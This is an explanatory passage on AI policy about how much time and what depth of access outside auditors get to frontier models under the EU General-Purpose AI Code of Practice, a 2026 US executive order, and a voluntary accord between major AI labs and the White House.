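Official commitments are more specific about the timing of auditors' access than about its depth. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At the same rate of testing, 20 business days would allow about four times as many runs, so a clean record could rule out a success rate about one-fourth as high. Charnock and colleagues put more weight on having time to design new tests and fix faulty ones.

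The Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access to the model means. It says that access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. On their reading, a company could meet the "best practice" standard with an API and a small amount of information about the model.

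A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release (Newsday, 2026). The framework behind the process was confidential. In a letter dated 9 September, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, and its coalition partners asked the White House to publish the framework.

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A hiring deadline doesn't guarantee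 auditors access beyond an API, and an auditor who examines internal controls might not test the company's models at all.
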